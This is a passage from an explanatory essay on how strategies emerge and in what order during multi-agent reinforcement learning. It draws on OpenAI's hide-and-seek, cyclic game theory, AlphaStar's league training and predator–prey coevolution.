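| Ramp defence | 110 | 80 | before 32 | after 214 |
| Box surfing | 380 | 282 | before 111 | after 746 |

Every run in this model goes through the phases in the same order, because the wait for each phase cannot begin until the previous wait has ended. But the onset time of box surfing differs almost sevenfold between the earliest and latest tenths of runs. The wait for surfing accounts for 92% of the variance in when surfing begins, so a run that builds forts quickly could easily take a long time to start surfing.

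In the model, chance differences in timing can also look like differences in how far runs can progress. By 500 million episodes, where OpenAI's plots end, about a quarter of the model's runs have not yet surfed. In a set of three runs, all three would have surfed by then only about 43% of the time. If every mean wait were twice as long, the share of runs that surf by 500 million episodes would fall from 75% to 40%, although every run would still be able to surf eventually.

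The means are also uncertain. If the gap of 270 million episodes is an average over three runs and the waits are exponentially distributed, the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 million to 1.3 billion episodes.

### Strategies that don't depend on each other

Without a prerequisite, the order is a race. Suppose that two strategies have mean waits of 25 and 75 million episodes and that agents can discover either at any time. The one that usually takes longer comes first with probability

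$$\frac{25}{25 + 75} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The usual order therefore appears in three quarters of runs, and the chance that three runs all show it is 0.75³, or about 42%. Someone who saw those three runs could easily conclude that the first strategy leads to the second. For the usual order to hold in 95% of runs, one mean wait would have to be 19 times as long as the other.

Box surfing comes close to this case. Even if ramp defence were not a prerequisite for surfing, and seekers could discover both ordinary ramp use and surfing as soon as there were forts to get into, the defence would usually come first. Once seekers have learned ramp use, hiders need 10 million episodes on average to learn the defence, while seekers need 270 million to learn to surf. From that point, surfing would come before the defence in only 10 out of 280 runs, or 3.6%. Surfing could also come before ramp use, so the total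 share would be somewhat higher. Three runs in which ramp defence came first would be expected with or without a prerequisite, so the reason to believe that surfing depends on ramp defence is the logic of the game.

### Do the published times fit?

Larger batches should not change how many episodes pass before an accident happens, because the chance per episode is the same. They should only reduce the hours, as OpenAI found for batches of 32,000 chunks or more. Smaller batches are a problem for the simple model. It has no place for the sharp failure at 16,000 chunks, because the agents would still have their accidents. An accident has to happen and the update has to learn from it, so the rate of discovery is the product of two chances:

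$$\text{rate} = P(\text{accident in an episode}) \times P(\text{the update learns from it})$$

A small batch leaves the first chance alone and may push the second close to zero.

More varied games should make agents more likely to stumble on a new strategy, because some layouts make this easy. This would shorten the waits between phases, and the long waits most limit how many phases fit into a training budget. The results of OpenAI's randomisation experiments are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because OpenAI reported no onset times for them.

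The published times are more regular than exponential waits would be. In the model, two independent runs reach ramp defence within 20% of each other only about one time in seven. Yet OpenAI's runs with the larger batches needed nearly the same number of episodes, and the network that used pooling instead of attention came within 10% of the standard one. If each figure is an average over three runs, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the chance of a close match between two of them rises to roughly one in four. Several such matches would still be surprising, so the early discoveries probably don't each depend on a single chance event.

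A more realistic version would break each discovery into many small improvements. A seeker may first bump into ramps, then drag them, then drag them towards walls, earning slightly more reward each time. If every discovery takes ten equal steps, with the same total mean wait, the standard deviation of the wait falls from 100% of the mean to about 32%. The two independent strategies with mean waits of 25 and 75 million episodes then appear in the reverse order in fewer than 1% of runs.

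This makes a stable order even harder to interpret. If discoveries build up gradually, two unrelated strategies can appear in the same order nearly every time just because one is harder. More runs of the same game wouldn't show whether the later strategy depends on the earlier one. A better test is to make the later strategy much easier to find, for example by starting many games with a ramp already against a wall, and check whether it now comes first. The order would flip if the strategies differed only in difficulty, but not if the earlier one were a prerequisite. The Tsinghua experiments with chosen starting positions did not test this, because their method could not let agents skip ahead.

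Gradual learning is less plausible for surfing. A seeker gains nothing from standing on a box until it can also move the box, so the start of surfing may depend on a rare accident. That would make its onset the least predictable of any phase, and surfing also has the fewest independent runs.

### Transitive and cyclic games

So far each new strategy has permanently beaten the old ones. In some games that isn't true, and a sequence of phases can repeat instead of ending.

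*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) studies games in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game is transitive if every strategy has a rating and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. It is cyclic if every strategy's wins and losses cancel out when it plays against all the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. The paper proves that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

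An invented example with three strategies shows how the parts combine. A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1. The numbers are the points the first-named strategy wins from the second.

| Match | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| B against C | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| C against A | −2 | +3 | +1 |

A is the strongest on average, but it loses to C, the weakest. Suppose an agent starts with C and trains only against its latest version. It learns B, which beats C, and then A, which beats B. Then it learns C again, because C beats A. Each new strategy beats the last, but after three steps the agent is back where it started. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes that beating the newest version means beating all the earlier ones. This assumption is true in a transitive game but not in this one.

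No single strategy is best in this game. A player who chooses A and C four times in nine each, and B once in nine, breaks even on average against any opponent. Such a mixture is a Nash equilibrium, which Balduzzi and colleagues use in place of a single best agent.

A cycle restricts the order of phases but does not fully determine it. In the example, an agent that starts with C goes through B and then A, while one that starts with A goes through C and then B. Three of the six orders can occur, depending on the agent's random starting strategy. The other three would require learning a strategy that loses to the current one. Two runs could therefore show different first phases even though each next phase follows from the same rule. After one full cycle, every phase has appeared, and further training adds no new ones.

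A partly observed cycle can look like steady improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues note that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. In principle, a strategy that emerged after surf defence could reveal a cycle in hide-and-seek, although Baker and colleagues think the game as it stands probably won't go beyond its six modes. The hiders' defences also seem to accumulate rather than replace each other. In surf defence they lock the ramps as well as the boxes, so the seekers can't go back to dragging ramps. A cycle is easier to imagine in games with a lone hider, who lacks the time to lock everything and might have to choose which attack to leave open.

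### Training against more than the latest version

The usual remedy for cycles is to train against many opponents at once. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing those opponents on Colonel Blotto. In this game, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the other player. Whoever wins the most areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find. For example, 4-4-2 beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-0-5, which beats 4-4-2.

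Plain self-play did worst. The best method kept a population and trained each useful member against the opponents it already beat or tied, ignoring those it lost to. Training rock to do better against paper would turn it into something like scissors, and the population would lose a distinct strategy. But in Blotto, self-play slightly outperformed two of the population methods when the comparison included every agent it had produced and not just the last, so part of its weakness had come from discarding its earlier strategies.

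Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people play for fun form the shape of a spinning top. Height is overall strength, and width is the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle. It narrows at the top because there is little room for differences in style among the strongest players, and at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything.

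Part of the argument is a proof that long cycles exist. If two players can exchange enough information through their moves before the result is settled, they can use their openings to signal which strategy they are following and then steer the game to a result fixed in advance. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible, including a very long cycle. Noughts and crosses allows any pattern among at least 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are contrived and weak, and a learning agent has no particular reason to find them, so the proof shows how long cycles can be but doesn't establish how often training falls into them.

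For the experimental part of the argument, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 agents for each of several board games, mostly search programs of different strengths plus some that tried to lose. They also analysed agents from StarCraft II. All nine real games had the spinning-top shape. The researchers then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available agent that beat the whole population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but those above a critical size reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

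Blotto did not have the spinning-top shape, because stronger play there needs an ever wider mixture of strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues' results may therefore overstate how badly self-play does in ordinary games. Czarnecki and colleagues' simulation may understate it, because agents were picked from a fixed collection and progress could not stall while a new strategy remained undiscovered, as it can in real training.

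The shape suggests that cycles should cause the most trouble in the middle of training, when agents are competent but not yet strong. It also suggests that agents with a good starting point need fewer opponents to avoid cycles, because they begin higher up, where the top is narrower. Cycles are still a practical obstacle. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), a paper on learning in games of this kind, methods that improve a strategy in small steps often stagnate in the cyclic part of a game.

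### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players build armies in real time, and each kind of army has others that counter it. DeepMind built the training system for its AlphaStar agents around the problem of forgetting and cycles.

The project's announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), also describes how training can lose strategies without cycling. Ordinary training concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve, so the others fall further behind and look worse than they are. This could affect the order of phases in any game, because the strategy that is quickest to learn may crowd out one that would have been better with more practice.

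The technical paper gives the design. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a "league" of 12 agents, each of which regularly added frozen copies of itself. The league had almost 900 members after 44 days. It contained three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, trained to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against all the frozen copies, and met the copies that beat them more often.
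- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

The designers sometimes reset the exploiters to their starting point so they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining old attacks. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at the game in general. If it finds one attack that works, the main agent has to learn a counter, and a frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the league, so the agent can lose to it again if it forgets that counter.

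In smaller experiments on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting as an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. A higher value means less forgetting.

| Opponents in training | Lowest win rate against past versions | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 46% | 1,519 |
| All past versions equally | 69% | 1,143 |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 70% | 1,273 |
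| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 71% | 1,540 |

Self-play produced strong agents, but they forgot how to beat some earlier opponents, and typically at least one old version could beat the new one more often than not. Training against all past versions equally prevented most of the forgetting. For the same amount of training, though, it produced agents rated 376 points lower, probably because they spent much of it on opponents they had already outgrown. With that gap, the self-play agent wins about nine games in ten. Combining self-play with training against past versions produced agents that were strong and forgot little. Adding the two kinds of exploiter then raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

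In the full league, the main agents improved steadily and the main exploiters did worse over time. The researchers computed the league's Nash equilibrium at successive points in training. It gave little weight to older members, which they read as a sign that training was not cycling. The armies that the agents built kept changing. The league evidently didn't stop strategies from being replaced, but it made it harder for the agents to forget how to counter old ones.

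This is good evidence that forgetting can be measured and reduced. It is little evidence about the order in which agents discover strategies, because AlphaStar began by imitating human games. Vinyals and colleagues explain this choice with an example that resembles the waiting-time model. An agent that fights well on the ground will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and random trial and error is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. Without any human data, the agent's rating in the small experiments was 149. Imitating human games removed the longest waits and also introduced many strategies at once that would otherwise have had to appear one after another. Vinyals and colleagues describe only one full league, so it is also unknown whether a second would have gone through the same armies in the same order.

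### Pursuers, evaders and attackers

Researchers met these questions long before in coevolution, where two populations of programs or robots evolve against each other and the fitness of each depends on the other. Pursuit is a natural test because one side's success is the other's failure, and it can easily produce a cycle. Suppose prey learn to dodge left. Predators then do better by aiming left, which makes dodging right better for the prey, so the predators learn to aim right. Soon the prey do best by dodging left again. The steps always follow in that order, but neither side gets better at the chase.

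In a 1998 paper, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano used coevolving predator and prey robots to study whether "arms races" arise in artificial evolution. Arms races may not arise, because a cycle like the dodging one gives neither side a reason to accumulate skills. Hide-and-seek differs because its agents can change the arena. A locked ramp stays locked for the rest of the game whatever the seekers do, whereas a dodge to the left only helps against a predator that isn't expecting it.

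Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, reports a contest of this type. Four defenders move sideways along one end of a grid and shoot at units that approach from the other. The attacker chooses the units' speed, health, lane and other traits. Hill describes a cycle in which the attacker threatens both sides of the board, the defenders learn to spread out, the attacker hides a strong unit behind a tough one, and the defenders learn to concentrate their fire.

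The evidence for the cycle is weak. According to its caption, the paper's graph of the arms race, with its dips and recoveries, is "representative of the observed dynamic rather than a plot of raw data". It shows what Hill believes happened, so it can't be used to measure when, or how often, one side overtook the other. The frequencies Hill did measure also don't fit well with the attackers alternating between strategies. After 500 episodes, the attackers used the two-unit column in 98.2% of games and the attack on both sides in 94.0%, so at least 92% of games included both. The attackers seem to have added the second strategy to the first instead of switching between them.

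Another of Hill's experiments better supports the idea of prerequisites. When the attacker trained against defenders that acted at random, the share of games with a two-unit column fell to 21.2%, and the share with an attack on both sides fell to 13.7%. Those games were much shorter, which left less time for any strategy, but the attacker also used each of these two only about a quarter as often per step. Defenders that trained against a random attacker hardly ever coordinated either. Both sides apparently needed a capable opponent before these strategies were worth learning. The experiment doesn't show which strategy came first, because Hill measured them only at the end.

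Hill trained 100 independent pairs of attackers and defenders on an ordinary laptop, for 500 episodes each. If Hill had reported the episode in which each strategy first appeared in each run, the results would have been better evidence about order than those of any of the larger projects. By the calculation used for OpenAI's three runs, 100 runs with the same order would show that at least 97% of all runs follow it.
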